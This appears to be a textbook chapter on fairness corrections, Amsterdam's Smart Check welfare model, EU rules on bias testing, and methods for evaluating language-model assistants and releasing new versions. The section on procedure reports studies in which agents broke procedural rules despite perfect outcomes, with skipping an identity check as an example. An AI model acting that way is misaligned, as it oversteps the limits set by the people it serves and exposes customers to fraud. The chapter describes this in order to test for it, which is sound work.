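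Reweighting makes the model less well calibrated. If the model can infer applicants' groups from other columns, an applicant in group B with a true risk of 8% scores about 5.8% after reweighting. This is just under the lender's cut-off of 5.9%, so the lender approves a loan on which it loses 90 on average. An applicant in group A with a true risk of 4% scores about 6.2%, so the lender refuses a loan that would have earned it 80. Reweighting fails if later applicants differ from those in the training data, and it does nothing for groups that the team did not include in the weights.

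**Constraining the training** means fitting the model to make as few errors as possible while keeping the gap in false positive rates below a set limit, such as two percentage points. This gives more direct control than reweighting, but it takes more computing, the team must retrain the model to change the limit, and a constraint met on training data may not hold on new data. The model could also meet the limit in an unwanted way, by wrongly refusing 75 more reliable people in group A, which would close the gap with group B without helping anyone in group B.

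Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, makes this objection in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university's magazine, Cursor, quotes her as saying there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, many of which may have nothing to do with why someone wanted equal numbers.

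**Adjusting the thresholds** gives each group its own cut-off without changing the model. The team can do this in an afternoon, reverse it as quickly and apply it to a model it bought. Suppose the lender raises the cut-off for group B until the false positive rate falls to 6.7%, which also lowers recall from 60% to 40%. Another 67 reliable borrowers get loans, worth 16,750 to the lender, but so do 40 more people who default, at a cost of 160,000. Those 40 people also get damaged credit records. Two applicants with identical scores can now get different decisions because of their group, which discrimination law may forbid. The lender would also need to know each applicant's group at the moment of decision.

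The evidence supports only modest expectations of fairness algorithms. In a study completed in 2020, Goedhart compared several of them across different applications at the City of Amsterdam. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, Goedhart concluded that the formulas don't always work as promised, and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the original dataset. Weerts's newer report concludes more broadly that fairness methods can measure how much a hiring algorithm favors men, but can't establish whether the difference is justified or who belongs in the comparison. The institute now recommends that the team doing the analysis include at least a lawyer, an expert in the field and a data scientist.

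### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam later tried reweighting on its own model, and journalists followed the attempt closely. When someone applies for welfare in the city, a caseworker decides whether to have the application investigated. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

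In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. An algorithm had contributed to a national scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud, and the city wanted to avoid another. Smart Check was meant more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much must pay it back, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million. These figures come from an MIT Technology Review investigation, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

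Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets, income, housing situation and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because they can reveal ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went for further checks. Under the procedure in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then confirmed that the application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

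The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

The city chose to equalize the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. It wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally on each group. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

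| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (1 − precision) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

This is the same pattern as in COMPAS. The figures imply that the city labelled 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones as worth investigating. Flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were also much more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts.

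The city had run the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked investigators to recheck the results, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which few organizations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

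To correct the model, the team gave more weight to applicants worth investigating who had a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and did the reverse for applicants with nothing to investigate. The gap in false positive share almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny. However, the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked. The formula rules out equality on every measure at once but does not prevent a better model from narrowing several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. A trade-off was still likely here, because reweighting the same 3,400 cases added no information.

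In late 2021, the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council advised the city to stop in March 2022. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a council member, told the reporters. According to a summary on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also thought that processing everyone's data was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and cut the number of inputs, but continued with the plan.

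Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing results by nationality could still leave migrant women, or those in certain neighborhoods, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

In a live pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model over several months. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people for investigation than before, although it was meant to reduce the number, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data in which more than half the cases were investigation-worthy. A higher threshold would have reduced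 the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

The city's own account is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is difficult to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding, although the newsroom worked from totals the city had calculated.

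It may be fair to call the bias results "inconclusive." Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

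Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for about another year. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

No amount of data could have met a requirement of certainty. A limit on the gap and a sample large enough to check it would have given the team a test it could pass or fail. But the model was increasing the number of investigations without finding more errors, which meant it had failed at its main purpose, so stopping it was reasonable even if the bias was partly due to chance.

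### Whether oversight worked or the project should not have begun

Amsterdam's experience can count as a success for oversight. The city tested the model before it could affect anyone, compared it with caseworkers, published what it was doing, tried it on a limited number of real applications and stopped when the results were poor. Several people who worked on the project regret stopping it more than they regret trying it. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, points out that the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city itself had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

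The critics think the city tested the wrong thing. De Zwart told the reporters that the city had used every tool in the responsible-AI kit on "fundamentally a bad idea", and asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, wondered whether the money could have paid for more personal contact between staff and residents. Amnesty International (2023) argued more generally that experience shows it is almost impossible to develop such systems free of bias. Safeguards may not persuade the people affected either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which summarizes a study of benefit recipients' views, reports that a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

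Amnesty's argument is weaker than it seems, because the caseworkers were biased too. The Participation Council had a stronger objection. It questioned the system's purpose and whether a problem affecting 3% of applications justified scoring everyone, and no bias test could have answered that. The council sent its advice 20 months before the pilot ended. The data scientists' tests limited the harm, but the city should have settled the council's objection before asking them to make the model fair.

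### Using sensitive data to detect bias

Amsterdam could compare results by nationality because it had that information. The lender does not record its customers' ethnicity, so it can't tell whether its model is biased against an ethnic minority. The GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so the lender can compare results by either under the ordinary rules.

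The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use the exception for bias testing. The amending regulation of July 2026 replaced this provision with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of those systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The reason given in the preamble is that bias can also come from the way an organization uses a system, and from systems that are not classed as high-risk. The lender could therefore use the exception for its assistant as well as for its loan model.

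The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Outside the high-risk providers' own duties, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The text of the article, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, then sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
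- The team limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymization (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorized people who are bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the team documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The team deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
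- The team records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment does not create a duty to test for bias. Article 10 will impose that duty on providers of high-risk systems from December 2027, and they can already rely on Article 4a to prepare. According to the National Law Review, when the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies asked for its scope to stay clearly limited and for the processing to be strictly necessary.

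The lender might ask a sample of borrowers to volunteer their ethnicity, store the answers apart from the loan files and let two analysts link them by code. It would first have to show that a substitute, such as estimating ethnicity from names and postal codes, would not be good enough.

The ban on access by other parties makes outside review harder, but a method used in Amsterdam could help. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists sent their code to the city, which ran it on the real data and returned only totals. An outside validator could test the loan model the same way, though it would have to trust the lender to run the code correctly.

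Deletion is harder to plan for. The bias in Smart Check appeared to change direction between the test and the pilot, so a correction that works now might not work a year later, and a lender that has deleted the ethnicity data can't check. It would have to ask a new sample of borrowers for their ethnicity, or justify from the start keeping the data until it can see how the first loans made with the corrected model turn out. The deletion condition also makes separate cut-offs by ethnicity hard to defend, because the lender would have to keep using the data in every decision.

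## Testing systems built on language models

The lender tests its loan model by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes. It has no recorded outcomes for its assistant, which runs on a language model rented from a supplier. The US guidance on model risk does not cover the assistant.

### What changes when a supplier trains the model

Data scientists can check a predicted loan default against whether the loan defaulted, but they often can't check a language model's reply against a single correct answer. A customer who asks how to lower next month's payment could get a dozen different replies that are all good, and another that reads just as well but quotes the wrong fee. Comparing replies word for word with a reference answer would fail most of the good ones.

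The model's choice of words is also partly random, so its answer to the same question can be right one time and wrong the next. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the lender's old test results may not hold for it. Errors are also more likely in tasks with many steps. An assistant that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a ten-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time.

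*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve started testing with "vibe checks", trying the system out and forming an impression. Fifteen relied on experts in the subject, and only three used a language model to grade the outputs. Many had results they could not act on, because they could not tell whether a bad answer came from the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the model itself.

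Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models. That is reasonable at the start, when nobody knows what to measure, but the lender can't tell from an impression whether its assistant fails 2% or 6% of customers. The interviews took place in early 2025, and more teams probably use model judges now.

### From traces to a test set

A team can often find out what to fix by reading the assistant's traces. Suppose the lender tries an early version on a few hundred willing customers. A data scientist and a customer-service supervisor read 200 traces, note what went wrong in each, and group the notes. At five minutes a trace, the reading takes about 17 hours.

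| Failure | Traces out of 200 | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Rambles or repeats itself | 19 | Shortens the prompt; no test yet |
| Quotes an outdated policy | 14 | Writes a criterion for a model judge |
| Doesn't pass a complaint to staff | 6 | Writes a criterion for a model judge |
| Gives details from another customer's account | 1 | Delays release; checks account numbers with code |

The traces also show where a failure began. If the assistant fetched last year's fee list, the data engineer has to fix the document store. If it fetched the current list and misquoted it, the data scientist should look at the prompt or the model.

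The team writes tests for failures that are frequent or serious. A single wrong-account reply is enough to justify a test. Reading 200 traces can still miss serious problems, since a failure that affects 1.5% of conversations has about a 5% chance of not appearing in them. At full volume, that failure would occur 300 times a month.

Each test needs a pass/fail criterion that two supervisors would usually apply in the same way, such as "every fee and deadline in the reply matches the policy in force that day". The team then builds a test set, mainly from real conversations with personal details removed, and adds rare cases, such as a customer who complains very politely. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), which draws on interviews with five practitioners, recommends adding new failures to the test set as the team observes them. The team must keep all these added cases separate from the random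 sample, because including them would distort any estimate of how often the assistant fails.

Experts label the conversations before anyone automates the grading. At the lender, a complaints officer will know that "I suppose I'll have to live with it" can count as a complaint, which a developer might miss. Code can then check exact details, such as account numbers, and a model judge can grade the rest.

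In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (2026), Hamel Husain argues that testing systems built on language models is ordinary data science under new names, and lists five faults that occur when teams skip it.

| Fault | How it could look at the lender | Husain's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Generic metrics | A dashboard of "helpfulness" and "coherence" scores | Read traces and measure the failures found there |
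| Unverified judges | Nobody has compared the judge's grades with a person's | Test the judge against human labels |
| Bad experimental design | A model invents 50 test questions; the judge scores replies from 1 to 5 | Start from real conversations; use narrow pass/fail criteria |
| Bad data and labels | Developers or contractors do the labeling | Have subject experts label, and keep doubting the labels |
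| Automating too much | Nobody on the team reads conversations anymore | Use models for the plumbing, but have people read the data |

Husain's list comes from a conference talk and personal experience, not from a survey. The interviews support parts of it, since one participant called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. Husain argues against automating too much because people don't know what they want from a system until they have seen its outputs.

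### Criteria drift

That claim comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study in which nine practitioners each had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria, writes a check for each one and keeps the checks that best match the user's grades. The participants thought aloud as they graded the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, which had picked out well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets.

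Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade without believing the output was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

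Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria depended on what the model produced and a new model produces different things. The study was small, used one short task that was not the participants' own, and did not test whether the revised criteria were better. Moving from "all" to "most" could mean that the participants understood the task better or had got used to the model's mistakes. When the lender's supervisors revise a criterion, they should therefore record why and regrade the earlier conversations.

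Later studies accept criteria drift and try to work with it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that derives criteria from outputs. It adds that scoring requires comparing groups to find what separates a high score from a low one. *RubricCraft* (2026) automates the search by looking for where several attempts at the same task diverge. In EvalGen's trial, eight of the nine participants were pleased that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. A model can therefore draft the criteria, but someone still has to decide which differences matter to customers.

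Drift also makes it hard to compare grades from different months. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) deals with this by asking people to rate the same control ideas in two rounds, then subtracting the change in each person's control ratings from their later ratings. The lender could mix the same 50 old conversations into each new batch. If supervisors failed five of them in March and eight in June, at least part of any rise in failures would come from stricter grading.

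### Validating a model judge

Husain recommends testing a model judge like any other classifier. The lender divides its expert-labeled conversations into three sets, as it did with its loans. The team takes examples for the judge's prompt from the first set and uses the second to improve the prompt. It holds out the third for a final test, which measures the judge's recall of failed conversations and its specificity, the share of good conversations it passes.

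Accuracy is as poor a guide here as it was for the loan model. If 4% of conversations fail, a judge with 80% recall and 95% specificity is 94.4% accurate, while one that passed every conversation would be 96% accurate.

The team should also check that the judge applies the criterion it is given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of the grading criterion and leaving the reply unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in the cases involving the model Gemma and 32.2% in those involving Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. The lender can run the same test on a few dozen conversations in an afternoon.

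Even a good judge helps only if finding a fault leads to action. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for taking food and drink orders, using software to simulate customers. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the automated check that decides whether a version passes had flagged none of them. In an overlapping batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems.

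Zhang and colleagues then examined the judge's notes on 220 conversations. The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them, and 114 of those notes described problems with the order or its confirmation. But the judge could grade only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Its grades also had no effect on the automated check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. The data point to the missing categories and unused grades at least as much as to the judge's blind spots, the explanation in the paper's title. The lender should base its judge's categories on the failures it found in traces, then plant a known failure and confirm that it blocks a release.

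### Correcting the judge's failure rate

Suppose the assistant is live and the judge flags 1,600 of the month's 20,000 conversations, or 8%. Some flags are wrong, and the judge misses some failures. If f is the true failure rate, the judge flags 80% of the failures and 5% of the good conversations:

0.08 = 0.80 × f + 0.05 × (1 − f)

f = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

The judge flagged 1,600 conversations as failures, of which 640 had failed and 960 were good. It missed another 160 failures, so the true failure rate was half the raw one. The Rogan–Gladen correction, proposed in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, estimates the true rate from the raw one by accounting for both kinds of error.

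The result depends heavily on the specificity, which the lender has only estimated. The failure rate would be 1.4% if the true specificity were 93%, and 6.5% if it were 97%. In a test on 100 good conversations, a difference of two percentage points in specificity is only two conversations.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. Let p be the share flagged among n conversations, r the recall measured on m₁ failures, and s the specificity measured on m₀ good conversations. Before a small-sample adjustment, the 95% margin is

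1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + f² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)

If the lender knew the judge's error rates exactly, only the first term would remain, and the margin would be half a percentage point. With recall and specificity each measured on 100 conversations, the margin is 5.5 points, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 9.5%. Grading more conversations with the judge would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 good conversations used to measure specificity. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the labels unequally in such cases. Their rule would assign about 170 labels to good conversations and 30 to failures here.

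The lender could also skip the correction and use 200 human labels directly. The table compares the options, using the same example and large-sample formulas.

| Use of 200 human labels | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct the judge; 100 good, 100 failed | ±5.5 |
| Correct the judge; 170 good, 30 failed | ±4.3 |
| Ignore the judge; label 200 random conversations | ±2.7 |
| Combine 200 random labels with the judge's grades | ±2.3 |

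Reading 200 random conversations works better than correcting the judge because failures are rare, so a judge with a 5% false alarm rate flags more good conversations than failed ones. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. None of the seven judges they tried gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, though one judge did on an easier benchmark.

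The last row of the table uses a tuned form of prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the failure rate in the human-labeled sample according to whether the judge flagged a larger or smaller share of conversations in that sample than in the whole month. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that even the basic form has lower variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues reply that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labeled sample has a different failure rate from the conversations being measured, while their own method does not. The lender can avoid that problem by labeling a fresh random sample each month, so it should use the combined method.

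The judge is more useful for finding failures for the team to read. About 40 of every 100 conversations it flags are real failures, compared with four of every 100 chosen at random. But the team can't use these failures to measure the judge's recall, because the judge flagged all of them and its recall would appear to be 100%.

No correction works if the judge flags nothing. The formula would then give the lender a failure rate of −6.7%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a flag rate of zero provides no information about the true failure rate.

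Corrections can also mislead when a team reuses them for a different model. Suppose the supplier's new version writes longer replies, and the judge's specificity on them is 92% instead of 95%. The assistant still fails 4% of the time, but the judge now flags 10.9% of conversations. The old correction converts that to an estimated failure rate of 7.8%, so the lender might reject a version that is no worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse result on biology questions, where a shared correction ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting recall + specificity − 1 separately for each model. The lender's judge scores 0.75, and random guessing would score zero. In the biology test, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's.

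The choice of judge adds uncertainty that these formulas leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. In one, a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Using three judges and three prompt wordings cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%.

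Evidence on how much the wording of the judge's prompt affects scores is mixed. In Messing's safety test, the wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance. But *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that changing the prompt's format moved scores by more than five points for one pairing of judge and model, and that the size and direction of the effect varied between pairings. The lender should therefore try a second judge and a second wording on its own conversations before it trusts one combination.

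### Error bars and new versions

Even with perfect grading, a test set's pass rate has a margin of error, because the test set is a sample of what customers might ask. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts standard survey statistics to language model evaluations. For pass/fail grades, the margin of error has the same formula as the one for the loan model's recall, with the share of questions passed replacing recall and the number of independent questions replacing the number of defaults.

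Questions are often not independent. Suppose the lender's test set has 500 questions, made up of 100 customer problems phrased five ways each. If the assistant fails 10% of the questions, the formula gives a margin of 2.6 points. But if it always gets all five versions of a problem right or all five wrong, the lender has in effect tested only 100 questions, and the margin is 5.9 points. Miller's clustered standard errors allow for anything between these extremes. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, accounts for related questions by resampling whole groups of them.

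Running each question several times reduces the effect of randomness in the answers on the overall score. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, Miller calculates that two runs per question cut the score's variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs could cut it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting, or "temperature", just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the system under test and can increase the variance between questions.

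When the supplier announces a new version, the lender should run both versions on the same questions and compare the results question by question. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 500 unrelated questions and the new one fails 35. Treated as two separate tests, the improvement is 3 points with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so it could be due to chance. But if both versions failed the same 25 questions, the old one alone failed another 25, and the new one alone failed another 10, a paired comparison has a margin of 2.3 points, which makes the improvement fairly convincing.

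In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that two typical models had to differ by 11 points on a 164-question coding test before an ordinary comparison could tell them apart. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated runs reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

The lender may only need to know that the new version is no worse. A "not statistically significant" result does not establish this, because almost no difference would be significant in a small test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that sets the largest acceptable difference in advance. It also compares two samples from the same version, where any apparent difference must be noise. The lender could require the whole confidence interval for the rise in failures to stay below two points.

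The judge may change too, if it runs on a supplier's model. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to distinguish a change in the system from a change in its judge, and simulates changes in the judge by switching to a smaller judge or a stricter prompt. The lender can save 200 old replies and have the judge grade them again every month. The replies are fixed, so if the grades change by more than they do between repeated runs, the judge has changed.

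### When the answer is right and the steps are wrong

Suppose the lender now lets the assistant move payment dates. The assistant must confirm the customer's identity, check that the contract allows the change, state the new date and any extra interest, get the customer's agreement and only then update the account. If the test customer is genuine, a test that checks only the updated account would pass an assistant that skipped the identity check, leaving a gap that a fraudster could exploit.

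Such cases are common in agent tests. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 traces in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a perfect outcome score. In 48 of them (83%), the model had broken at least one procedural rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found violations in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and in 76% to 78% of a Mistral model's. Counting only successes without violations also changed the ranking of the models.

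These figures don't measure how much harm the violations would do. The most frequent violation in *Willful Disobedience* was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which broke the rules but doesn't necessarily affect the result. Another was doing arithmetic without the required calculator, which could give a customer a wrong total. A test that penalized every departure from the expected path could also fail an agent that had found a better one. The lender should therefore test only the steps that protect someone, and report outcomes and procedure separately.

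Code can do much of this grading by searching the trace for an identity check, a stated date and the customer's "yes", in that order, before the update. A model judge can assess whether the explanation was clear, but it needs the whole conversation and the record of tool calls. For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' test customers mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm an order anyway. A judge would need to know what was already in the order to assess the final reply.

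The team should run these tests on dummy accounts, reset the accounts after each run and repeat every task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so a single successful run is weak evidence of reliability. To find out whether customers are better off with the assistant, the team needs an experiment with real users, because these tests don't measure that.

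### NIST's publications of 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued three documents on evaluation in 2026. The first, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST collected comments on it until March 31 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). Princeton University researchers submitted their findings on the reliability of agents as directly relevant to the draft (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, leaves agents out of its best-practice document because their reliability, the software around the model and the test environment raise further questions.

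NIST AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its expected accuracy on similar ones. The lender needs to know the expected accuracy, because customers won't repeat its test questions. The paper's statistical method is a regression that also estimates each question's difficulty. NIST demonstrated it on 22 models and three benchmarks, and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

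The draft closest to the lender's needs is NIST AI 200-2, which came out in August. It sets out a four-stage method for organizations to design their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). It covers statistical models, language models and agents, so the lender could use one plan for both its loan model and its assistant.

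## Releasing in stages and by controlled experiment

A team that has tested a new version on past cases still doesn't know how people will react to it. Customers may trust it too much, or give up on it halfway through. The team can find out by releasing it to a few people first, then to more as evidence comes in.

### Four stages

Suppose the lender has a new version of its assistant that passed every test.

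| Stage | At the lender | What the team can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The new version drafts replies to real questions, but customers see only the old version's | Crashes, speed, cost, and how often the versions disagree | How customers react |
| Small release | 5% of customers get the new version for a week | Frequent or severe faults in live use | Small changes in rare outcomes |
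| Randomized experiment | Half the customers get each version for six weeks | Whether the new version changes the outcomes the team measures | Slow effects, and outcomes the team doesn't measure |
| Full release | Everyone gets the new version | Rare faults, and behavior under full load | What would have happened with the old version |

Shadow running is another name for the silent testing that hospitals used on the sepsis model. It puts no customer at risk, provided the team blocks the tools that would let the new version move a payment date. The method suits the loan model, which gives one score per application. If the current and candidate models disagree on 400 of the month's 10,000 applications, officers can read those files. It works less well for the assistant, because the customer's second message responds to the old version's first reply, and the conversation might have gone differently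 if the new version had been the one replying.

A 5% release gives the lender about 230 conversations in a week. A fault that affects 1% of conversations has a 90% chance of appearing at least once. But if the new version raised the complaint rate from 2% to 2.5%, the team would expect only one extra complaint that week.

The team should pick the 5% at random, because volunteers may be more patient than other customers. It should then compare the 5% with another random group on the old version. Microsoft Office has released software this way. *Safe Velocity* (2019; abstract on the Experimentation Platform site) describes releasing to successively larger groups of users, called "rings", with a controlled experiment in each, and examines hundreds of such releases.

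The team should not combine results from stages that split customers between the versions differently. Suppose the complaint rate for both versions rises from 1% to 3% after the lender increases its interest rates. If the new version served 5% of customers in the week before the increase and 50% in the week after, its combined complaint rate would be 2.8%, compared with 1.7% for the old version, although they performed equally well.

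### When randomizing is wrong or impossible

A randomized experiment assigns treatments by chance, which is easiest to defend when nobody knows which version is better and both meet the standard that everyone is owed. If tests showed that the new assistant often ignored complaints, the lender could not ethically give it to half its customers to measure the harm. For the same reason, a hospital should not withhold a warning system it knows saves lives.

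Some outcomes are too rare to measure in an experiment. If the assistant reveals another customer's details once in 20,000 conversations, an experiment with a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate would take nearly four years. The lender has to prevent such faults by design and test for them directly. Other outcomes, such as defaults, take too long to appear for an experiment to measure them.

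People can also carry what they learn from one version to the other. A loan officer who sees the candidate model's scores in the morning may judge the current model's scores differently in the afternoon. The lender could assign each branch to one model instead, but with ten branches it would have only ten units to compare. If it intends to switch every branch eventually, it can switch them in random order and compare them with the branches still waiting. A before-and-after comparison is weaker, because a rate increase or a holiday can also change the results.

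### Designing the assistant's experiment

The lender should assign customers, not conversations, to a version. Otherwise, a customer could get advice from the old version on Monday and complain about it to the new version on Tuesday. The assignment also needs an identifier that doesn't change. In 2020, a bug at Microsoft gave some users duplicate device IDs. A few days after those users received new IDs, an experiment that used device IDs triggered an alert about uneven groups.

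The main measure should reflect what the assistant is for. The lender might choose the share of customers who don't get in touch again about the same problem within a week, and hope to raise it from 70% to 72%. Because that share includes customers who gave up, the lender also needs guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse for the release to go ahead. These could be complaints, missed payments and the failure rate in a sample of conversations that supervisors grade. As with other release criteria, the team sets the limits before it sees any results.

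The sample size depends on the smallest change the team wants to detect. For a rise in complaints from p₁ to p₂, the number needed in each arm (the group on one version) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. For a rise from 2% to 2.5%:

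n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0244) / 0.000025, or about 13,800

The two arms together need 27,600 conversations, or about six weeks of traffic. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortcut for the size of each arm, 16 × variance / (smallest change)², which comes to about 14,100 here.

A rise of half a percentage point means 100 more complaints a month. To detect a rise half as large, the lender would need about 52,000 conversations in each arm, which would take more than five months. Choosing the sample size therefore means deciding how much harm to risk overlooking, so management should agree to the choice.

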